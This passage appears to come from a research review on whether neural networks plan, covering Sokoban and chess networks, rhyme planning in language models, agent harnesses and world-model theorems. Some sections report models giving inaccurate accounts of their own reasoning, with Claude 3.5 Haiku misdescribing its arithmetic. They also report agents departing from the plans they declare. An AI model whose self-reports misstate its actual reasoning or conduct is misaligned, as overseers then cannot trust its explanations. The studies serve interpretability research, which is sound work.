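But the network chooses the route that connects first and suppresses the rest, rather than adding up the reward for each route. Shorter routes usually connect first because a path grows by a limited distance with each run of the layers. If a route grew from each end by one square per run, a seven-square route would connect after four runs and a thirteen-square route after seven. To test this explanation, the researchers placed both of these routes in the network's memory with a few squares missing. The network chose the longer route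 when each was missing two squares, but the shorter route when the longer one was missing three and the shorter one two.

The network therefore favors short routes because it completes them first, not because it has computed that they take fewer moves. It generates competing partial paths, checks them against obstacles and keeps one. This comes close to the definition of search in the earlier paper and supports much of Bush and colleagues' interpretation. However, the competition is between routes for a box, which doesn't show that the network lays out several solutions to an entire level and chooses the one with the highest predicted value.

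Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a learned optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They regard the path activations as a kind of value, since targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. This interpretation is reasonable, but the definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and these activations don't represent the penalty for each step. Whether the network qualifies depends on how closely the activations must correspond to an objective, and Hubinger and colleagues don't make this clear.

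The account doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to the board can alter the chosen route. But the researchers found the main mechanisms in four more networks with the same design, trained from different starting points, so these mechanisms are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The account also predicted a way to improve the network. The original network failed on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it ran, apparently because path activations faded over long distances. Multiplying the strength of the connections that maintain these activations by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25. A network that had only memorised routes would be unlikely to improve in this way.

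### Future moves in one pass of a chess network

Unlike the DRC, the policy network from Leela Chess Zero, the best-studied chess network, cannot spread a calculation over many steps. It normally works with a tree search. Without the search, it processes each position in a single pass and outputs a probability for each legal move. It fails Garfinkel's test, but it could still plan in Carlsmith's looser sense if it ran something like a simulation within that pass.

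Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a simulation in Leela, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Without search, it earns a rating above 2600 in online play. It was trained on data from searches by an earlier Leela, so it learned to imitate the results of planning. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the squares involved in a future move.

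In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4 with checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, while one that only recognises promising knight sacrifices might not.

Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 puzzles down to about 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as moving or removing a piece, that greatly affected the full network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then used *activation patching*, running the full network on the original position but replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the network then gave the correct move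 a much lower probability, it must have relied on information in the original activations.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land would reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13% on average. Patching the most important other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been altered, would reduce it only to about 37%. In the last layers, the first move's destination mattered most, as expected when the network is about to output its move.

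Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the future move to the present one. An *attention head* copies information between squares, with a separate weight for each pair. The network has 360 heads and about 1.5 million such weights for each position. In one head in layer 12, the researchers zeroed only the weight for copying from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to cut a 50% probability for the correct move to 18% or less. Zeroing all the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

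Other heads link squares that are a knight's move apart, or a bishop's or rook's. In puzzles where the winning line continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from that move's destination. The network could still represent the move but had more difficulty using its consequences. In 60% of these puzzles, the change would again have cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

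A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. The interventions also show that the network uses the information stored on that square. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The square of the opponent's reply didn't have a similar effect of its own, which is puzzling if the network considers how the opponent will answer. The researchers suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most cases.

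The findings of Jenner and colleagues weaken one argument against planning within a single pass. Garfinkel thought eight layers were far too few for meaningful planning, but fifteen are evidently enough to follow a short line of moves. They also note that the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues has a similar design and strength, so it may look ahead too. In that case, "chess without search" would mean only that the network had no external search algorithm.

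### Longer lines and alternative moves

A network can follow one line of play without comparing it with another, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their methods to longer lines and then to positions with two good moves.

Disturbing the destination of the fifth move (the player's third) affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seemed close to the network's limit. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination with low accuracy, though still better than a probe of a random network did. The network's look-ahead therefore gets weaker with distance, unlike that of a search program that examines every line to a fixed depth.

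Cruz found that the effects depended heavily on which moves shared a destination. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most important when a piece landed on a square, the opponent captured it there, and the next move went somewhere else. The head responded to this pattern in much the same way at the start of a line as later on. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that didn't.

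A general look-ahead procedure would reuse a mechanism at different points in a line of play, as this network does. But the mechanism depends on where captures occur, so it could also be an elaborate form of pattern recognition. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

To study alternative lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, in which the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the first move of one line made the network more likely to choose the other, and disturbing the third move often had the same effect. So information about the future of both lines influenced the choice between them, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one winning line.

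This doesn't quite show that the network compares the lines internally, because its probabilities must add up to one. Suppose it gives two moves a score of 2 each, so that each has a probability of 50%. If a disturbance lowers the second score to 1, the first move's probability rises to 73%, even though its score is still 2. The network could have followed each line separately and compared them only in the final calculation of the probabilities.

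Scoring each move separately would still be more than retrieving a stored answer, since each score would depend on a predicted future. But it would differ from AlphaZero's tree search, which uses the results for one move to decide which move to examine next. Cruz also found that when both lines matched the capture pattern, the layer-12 head carried information back within each line but not between them. This fits separate calculations better than a search that uses the results of one line to guide the examination of another.

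### Winning moves that the network rejects

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so their work does not show what happens inside a network that plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues report that a chess network sometimes finds a puzzle's winning move in a middle layer, but later layers override it. Researchers commonly read a move from a middle layer by applying the network's final calculation directly to that layer's activations, skipping the later layers.

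They suggest that the final layers favour safe moves over aggressive ones, which would explain why the network might reject a winning sacrifice. But an override doesn't show whether the middle layer found the move by looking ahead or by recognising a familiar kind of attack.

A preference for safety may be reasonable. Many sacrifices lose, and a network that can follow only a few short lines may do better over a whole game if it tends to avoid them. Every puzzle is designed to have a winning move, so caution hurts a player there without bringing the usual benefit.

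Bush and colleagues' third condition, that plans influence actions, makes more sense if it requires plans to influence an agent's actions generally, not to decide every one. If the middle layer did find the winning move by looking ahead and later layers overrode it, it would be odd to conclude that the network plans only when it plays correctly. People also see a promising sacrifice, distrust it and choose something safer.

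In most of these puzzles, the network had already found the winning move, and weakening its bias toward cautious moves was enough to make it play that move. Someone who saw only the network's final choice would probably misdiagnose the failure as not looking far enough ahead, and might try to fix it with more layers or more training on long combinations.

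## Planning in language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs a forward pass over the text so far, adds the resulting token to the text and runs again. It could plan inside these passes, where no reader would see it, or in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A program that calls the model could also do the planning. An agent that repairs software may plan in all three ways, so the question of whether "the model" plans is often ambiguous.

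### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, writes rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected it to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

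To trace the calculation, the researchers built an approximate substitute for the network out of 30 million *features*. A feature is a number that is usually zero and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or a rhyming sound. The researchers worked back from the final word and found that some of the features that contributed to it were active at the line break, before the second line began. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible final words, "rabbit" and "habit".

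The researchers then tested this explanation on the original network. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. In another test, changing the features at any other token had no effect on the ending. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

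In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written about a peaceful night, but with the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The 70% measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model improvised in the others or their substitute model lacked the right features. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The study is strong evidence that a language model can choose a word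 in advance and write toward it, but it doesn't show how often models do this.

The plan also remains available after the forward pass that produced it. A transformer keeps the activations for earlier tokens, and its attention heads can copy information from them in later passes. The choice of "rabbit" can therefore guide the whole line without appearing in the text. It partly fills the role that Bratman and colleagues give to plans, because it rules out most ways of continuing the sentence. But the experiments don't show that the model drafted a line for each candidate and compared them, as a search would.

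### Planning and improvising

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed two criteria for distinguishing planning from improvisation. First, a planning feature must encode a future token, which means that applying the network's final calculation directly to the feature ranks that token among those it most strongly promotes. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the text. If a feature encodes the future token but matters only immediately before that token appears, the model counts as improvising. Nainani and colleagues do not classify cases where the future token already occurs in the prompt or where suppression makes the output nonsensical.

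Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected only the final word, where the model combined the sound of "grab it" with the suggestion of compulsion in "had to". Gemma produced the rhyme without planning it, so a rhyme alone is not evidence of planning.

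Gemma sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one exercise, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Across 60 short exercises, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

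Nainani and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemma, before and after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow requests. The earlier version consistently solved the exercises that the tuned version solved by improvising, but did worse on those that involved planning. It still planned in some of them, so they conclude that tuning refines an ability the model already has. Their evidence that the ability exists before tuning is stronger than their evidence that tuning improves it, because they had selected exercises that the tuned version solved, so the earlier version could not have done better, and the exercises that involved planning may have been harder.

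### Whether larger models plan more

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward from backward planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. This would only be forward planning, because the model would have written "is" in between anyway.

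Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the later word to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an". Multiplying those features by five where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in the mid-sized models, which therefore seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

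In couplets, however, even the largest Qwen model usually did no backward planning. It began the second line with little preparation, then retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line near the end and chose a word that matched. When Hanna and Ameisen substituted a different rhyming sound, the model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the words it wrote before the rhyme made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did.

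Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in the larger models of all three families. The effect seemed specific to rhyming. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

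But only one of the models that Ma and Rui tested by intervention, Gemma-3-27B, used the information at the line break. When they replaced its activations there with those from a run with a different first line, the model adopted the other line's rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer. Copying only the information that five attention heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced about 90% of this effect. In the other models, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, changing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, but changing those at the last word of the first line did affect it. Those models apparently kept using information from the word they had to rhyme with, rather than a choice stored at the line break.

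The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. It also concerns the rhyming sound, so it doesn't show that Gemma had chosen a particular word or was writing toward it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Ma and Rui's result, but part of the difference may come from how planning is defined. *What's the plan?* counts a representation of the rhyming sound at the end of the first line as forward planning, and a model that keeps referring back to the last word of that line could have such a representation.

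Larger models plan better on some tasks, but size alone doesn't guarantee it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during training, it still continues from the correct "an" in the text. Training a model on its own output would make it continue from its own mistakes, which might produce more planning, but their experiments don't test this.

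### Written reasoning as thinking time

Written reasoning lets a language model do more sequential computation before it answers, because each pass through the network can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. If a network has L layers and generates n tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of calculations grows from L layers to roughly n × L. With 50 layers and 1,000 tokens, the chain can be roughly 50,000 layers long, with no change to the network's parameters.

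A model that answers better after writing more meets Garfinkel's thinking-time criterion, if the text counts as part of the agent along with the network. But it isn't necessarily planning in Carlsmith's sense. In the shell game, for example, the written steps only record the ball's position.

Developers now let users choose how much a model writes. Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI released in August 2026, has four effort levels, according to *Grok 4.6*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. In a comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, Artificial Analysis reports that the model wrote about 36,000 tokens per task in its tests at the second-highest level, of which 19,000 were reasoning. This setting resembles search depth in a chess program, but each extra simulation in a chess program examines a possible future, while an extra token may serve any purpose.

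More reasoning does not always improve a model's results. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and web searches, without restricting how it reasoned. The model wrote more and more, but its success rate peaked after 200 training steps and then fell, partly because it increasingly ran out of room for its text. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found two separate abilities in results on formally specified planning problems. One, called structural enumeration, stayed flat across model sizes and reasoning budgets.

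### Whether the written steps determine the answer

A model can write steps that look like the source of its answer but get the answer another way. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59 and traced its calculation. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, the reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

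The model gave that explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have determined the answer. The example shows that a model can be wrong about its own calculations, but it doesn't show that reasoning written *before* an answer is useless. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that such reasoning often misrepresents what happens inside the network. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about their research, compares this with the rhymes. In one mathematical example, the reader writes, the model decides which number the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it. On this interpretation the model does plan, but it chooses the answer before it writes the visible steps, just as it chose "rabbit" before it wrote the line of verse.

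There is also evidence that written reasoning contributes to a model's answers. Deng and colleagues trained one version of a model with 30 billion parameters to write only structured plans, without the free reasoning that normally accompanied them. Its average score fell from 66.6 to 46.8, and its reasoning shrank from about 4,900 tokens to 1,200. The two versions learned from different examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time. Still, the drop is hard to explain if the free reasoning had no effect on the answers. The text can contribute to an answer even if it doesn't accurately record how the model reached it.

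A further problem with plans for action is that the agent may write a sensible plan and then do something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave written plans to agents that run in a simple loop of writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. Each agent could always see its plan but did not have to follow it. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out all the plan's checkable steps in order, with any number of extra actions in between.

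The agents followed between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the tasks. They followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten. Some departures may have been sensible responses to what the agent found. Still, someone who read these plans would often have been wrong about what the agent would do.

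### Programs that enforce a plan

Oota and colleagues then replaced the loop with programs that each enforce one kind of plan, which the model chooses. One fixes all the steps beforehand, another revises the remaining steps after each result, a third assigns subgoals to separate workers, and a fourth carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best outcome. With these programs, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs.

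These results support enforcing plans, but the large gain may overstate the value of planning before acting. The program that tries several plans did best on the household tasks, but it depends on a simulated kitchen that can be reset for each attempt, which makes it a selection process in Demski's terms. A robot in a real kitchen couldn't reset it, so it would have to choose a plan before acting. The models were also poor at choosing a program. For every combination of model and task set, always using the best single program worked better than letting the model choose.

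### Expecting planning to emerge

Deng and colleagues object to a common way of building agents, in which designers train a model that reasons freely before it acts and expect it to learn to plan. They call such an agent a reactive policy with adaptive computation, and write it as

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, z) · p(z | s), summed over z

where s is the agent's estimate of its situation, z is whatever it writes before acting, and a is its action. Nothing in this formula requires z to predict what an action would lead to. "Reactive" therefore has an unusual meaning here, since these agents may do a great deal of computation per decision. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, similarly describe language-model agents as "fundamentally reactive" in long tasks.

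The alternative that Deng and colleagues propose divides the work into three stages:

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, c) · p(c | s, u) · p(u | s), summed over u and c

The agent decides whether to plan (u), writes a plan (c) that alternates proposed actions with predicted states, and then acts. Mathematically, this is still a policy of the kind they criticise, with z made up of u and c. It differs in that the designers specify what part of the text must contain and train the model to produce it.

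An early version was a single model trained on records of a program that called separate models to decide, plan and reason. This is compilation in Nilsson's sense, except that the trained model still plans when it runs. The main version, a 30-billion-parameter model, was trained on another model's free reasoning, to which a further model had added decisions and plans. After further training by trial and error, it averaged 71.3 across 11 sets of tasks. Another model of the same size that reasoned freely averaged 74.2 but wrote about twice as many tokens.

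The evidence that predicting future states improves accuracy is weak. When Deng and colleagues replaced the predicted states and actions in the training examples with unstructured text, the score fell only from 66.6 to 65.2. The comparison used 330 questions, three times each, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Training on the original free reasoning, with no added plans, scored 65.3 and used 22% fewer tokens than the full method. Even after the final training, the agent wrote plans of two or more steps on only 15% of its turns, although one step can stand for several actions.

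The method did better in the comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model whose reasoning kept growing. After 400 training steps, it succeeded in 56.2% of attempts, against 47.6% for that model, and used about a third fewer tokens. However, it had first learned from a stronger model's examples. When both kinds of reasoning came from actions by the same stronger model, the structured kind was better by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The experiments therefore support giving an agent's reasoning some structure, mainly to save computation, more than they support the claim that agents without this structure fail to plan.

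### Planning without the model

A surrounding program can also do the planning itself. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built such a program for a version of Battleship, adding its parts one at a time. The player has 40 shots to find ships that cover 14 squares of an 8 by 8 board, and may ask up to 15 questions. About 10% of the information the player receives is wrong.

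The simplest version keeps a set of 500 possible ship layouts, updates them after each result, and fires at the square most likely to contain a ship, without asking any questions. The next version simulates the result of each possible shot or question and prefers those that should most reduce its uncertainty. Later versions revise their strategy when their predictions are poor, and the last can call a small language model to do this.

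| Player | Turns that call a language model | Games won, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that tracks possible layouts | 0% | 50.0% |
| The same program with planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| With planning and fixed rules for revision | 0% | 55.6% |
| With planning and revision by a language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

Planning raised the win rate by 24.1 percentage points without any calls to a language model. The confidence intervals for the first two programs overlap slightly, since one ends at 62.9% and the other starts at 61.1%, although Jung and Son say they don't. The difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, as a standard test that treats all the games as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01.

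The simulation may not have caused the whole gain. The planning program asked about 12 questions per game, while the simpler one asked none, and Jung and Son didn't test a program that asked questions without simulating their results. They also changed the rules for asking questions when they added revision, so the lower win rates in the next two rows don't show that revision is harmful.

GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, did about as well alone as the planning program did without it. A program and a model's written reasoning can therefore reach a similar level of play. However, Battleship is unusually easy to turn into a program because its rules are short and its possible layouts are easy to simulate. The 4.3% measures how often this program's rules called a small model in this game, not how much of an agent's competence comes from language models in general.

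### Where the agent ends

Other systems divide each act of planning between the program and the model. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2026), the model proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates how good those results are. The method combines these outputs in a search several steps deep. This resembles MuZero, with a language model in place of its specialised networks. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), the knowledge that agents use to predict the world is usually spread across the model's parameters, its prompts, stored records, tools and the controlling program.

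Whether such a system contains a planner therefore depends on what counts as the agent. Under Carlsmith's looser definition, something like a simulation must help determine the output. The smallest part that meets this definition, or comes closest to it, varies between systems.

| System | Smallest part that plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet | The network and its stored activations, arguably | Chooses a later word and writes toward it |
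| Gemma-2-2B writing the same couplet | None found | Chooses the rhyme at the last word |
| Deng and colleagues' agent | The network and its written text | Predicts the states that proposed actions would lead to |
| Fact-augmented lookahead | The model and the search procedure | The model predicts results, and the procedure searches through them |
| Battleship program with planning | The program alone | Simulates the results of shots and questions |

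The Haiku entry is uncertain because representing a future word falls short of simulating a future. In the other cases, the boundary has practical consequences. Replacing the language model in the last Battleship program would leave most of the program's planning intact. Deng and colleagues' model would keep its habit of writing plans if moved to a different program, but making it act before it had written anything could prevent it from planning this way. Haiku could still choose its rhyme at the line break.

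## Whether competence at many goals requires a world model

Planning programs such as MuZero run their rollouts on an explicit world model. Roboticists have long disputed whether a capable agent needs a model of any kind. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) rejected designs in which separate processing units pass each other representations of the world. He built mobile robots that ran several activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action, and the robots operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. He argued that the world is its own best model because a robot can look at it whenever it needs to know something.

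A robot can sense facts about the present, such as a chair in its path, but it can't sense what would happen if it pushed the chair. Brooks's robots show that an agent can do some things well without an explicit model, but not that it could do well at whatever goal it was given. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whatever its design.

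### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state in full, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. Every state must also be reachable from every other by some sequence of actions. The five-square corridor meets all these conditions. Sokoban does not, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and neither does any task in which the agent can permanently break something.

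A simple goal is a set of states or actions that the agent has to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build harder goals by putting simple ones in sequence and allowing alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot can succeed either by completing a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

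The agent is a policy that takes a goal as input along with the history, and always gives the same action for the same input. Two numbers describe its competence, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works or is trained.

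Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of this probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The same holds for every state, action and next state, so the estimates make up a world model. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The bound guarantees the same accuracy for an agent with δ = 0.5 only if it remains that competent on goals up to depth 101, and for one with δ = 0.9 only up to depth 501. An agent that often fails can therefore still contain an accurate model, provided that it keeps some competence on very long goals.

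### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the floor of the corridor is slippery on square 3, so that moving right from there reaches square 4 only 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the agent, which starts on square 1, an either-or goal. The agent must try the slippery move ten times. If its very first move is to the right, it achieves the goal by succeeding *at most* k times; if its first move is to the left, by succeeding *more than* k times.

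The agent's first move commits it to one of the bets. The researcher varies k and notes where the agent's choice changes.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move | First moves allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | left | left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | left | either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | right | either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | right | right |

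The best agent switches to the right at k = 7, so the researcher estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take a bet that is only half as good as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. With more tries, the proportion of successes is likely to vary less, so the estimate improves. Each try counts as two sub-goals, one for making the move and one for its result, and the first move adds another. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 tries.

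The researcher needs to see only the agent's first move for each bet. For the proof to estimate one probability from N tries, the agent needs to choose well in only about N such bets, not be competent at every goal of a given depth.

### What a capable agent need not know

The recovered model can leave out rare events. If P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability. In 25 tries the event most likely never happens, so the best agent bets on "at most 0" and the researcher estimates the probability as zero. An agent can thus do perfectly at goals of this depth while making the same choices it would make if the rare event were impossible.

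Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for goals it must reach with its very next step, its policy can't be used to narrow down any single transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Someone who always plays the better of two slot machines may have no idea whether it pays out 2% of the time or 90%. The proof uses the extreme case of an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the choices carry no information about them. A longer goal can require the agent to compare how often one action succeeds with how often it fails, and that comparison depends on the action's actual probability of success.

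Competence at many goals also doesn't require a full understanding of causes. Suppose a workshop contains a pump and a fan, one of which drives the other. To reach any goal in the workshop, an agent only needs to know how likely each combination of running and stopped machines is after each action. If someone disconnected one of the machines, the agent would also need to know which one drives the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that agents that adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

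### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could have at most five different results in a given state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and recovered a model from each agent's choices.

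With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Raising the maximum depth to 600 reduced the errors only to 0.155 and 0.031. The agents with 500 steps had seen each combination of state and action about five times on average, so their own estimates of the probabilities must have been poor, and using deeper goals could not correct them.

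At every goal depth, each agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem's competence condition has to hold for every goal, so its bound did not apply to these agents. The recovered models were still accurate when the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, because no realistic agent would meet the condition exactly.

However, the researchers had built these agents around an explicit world model, which each agent consulted to choose its bets. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one, and the evidence for that is still the proof. The method would also be hard to use on a large scale, since even this small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of questions.

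### Agents that randomise or cannot see

The theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and a depth of 51, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.18 rather than 0.1. His proof also requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that chooses its first move by tossing a coin wins every either-or bet half the time. Since even the best agent's probability of winning is at most 1, the coin-tosser does at least half as well as the best agent. It therefore meets the condition for δ = 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing. The calculations above for δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 therefore apply only to agents that don't randomise.

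Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds when the agent can see only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the bets have no time limit. In the slippery corridor, a blindfolded agent that wandered at random would eventually make the required move ten times, so the only decision that matters is which bet to take. To choose well, the agent must know the probability, but it doesn't need to know where it is or whether it has achieved the goal.

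Cifuentes acknowledges that this depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, no policy could do better than any other, so the agent would need no model. He also suspects that the theorem could fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would then be a poor strategy.

His explanation makes the original theorem look less surprising. By his account, the goals in the proof depend only on the one probability that the researcher wants to know, so an agent naturally needs to know that probability to do well at them. A sceptic could accept the theorem and still doubt that competence at cooking, driving or repairing machines requires accurate transition probabilities.

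Cifuentes partly meets this objection by showing that simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the either-or goal with ten tries lists 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. His version lists only two, such as "succeed on the next try" or "fail on each of the next four". If an agent prefers one success to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one success, then

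(1 − P)⁴ ≤ P ≤ (1 − P)³

which puts P between about 0.28 and 0.32. A real agent might well face choices of this sort, for instance between a plan that relies on one lucky break and a plan that works only if nothing happens for a while. But a good cook makes few choices that depend so finely on a probability, and nobody has shown how much of a model an ordinary range of goals would require.

### The good regulator theorem

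People often cite a much older result for the same conclusion. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that anyone who designs a controller for any system, such as airport traffic, must model that system. They added that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must also model its surroundings.

Their theorem concerns a system with states S, a regulator with responses R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the standard example is a thermostat. S is then the changing outside temperature, R the heating and Z the temperature indoors. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

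H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. By this measure, a heater that held a room at exactly 45°C would be a perfect regulator.

A thermostat illustrates the core of the proof. If it chose at random between two settings in the same weather, and the settings led to different indoor temperatures, it would not be optimal, because it could always make the temperature more predictable by favouring one of them. Any settings that an optimal thermostat mixes in the same weather must therefore lead to the same temperature, and a designer can simplify it by keeping just one setting for each kind of weather. So the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from states of the system to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

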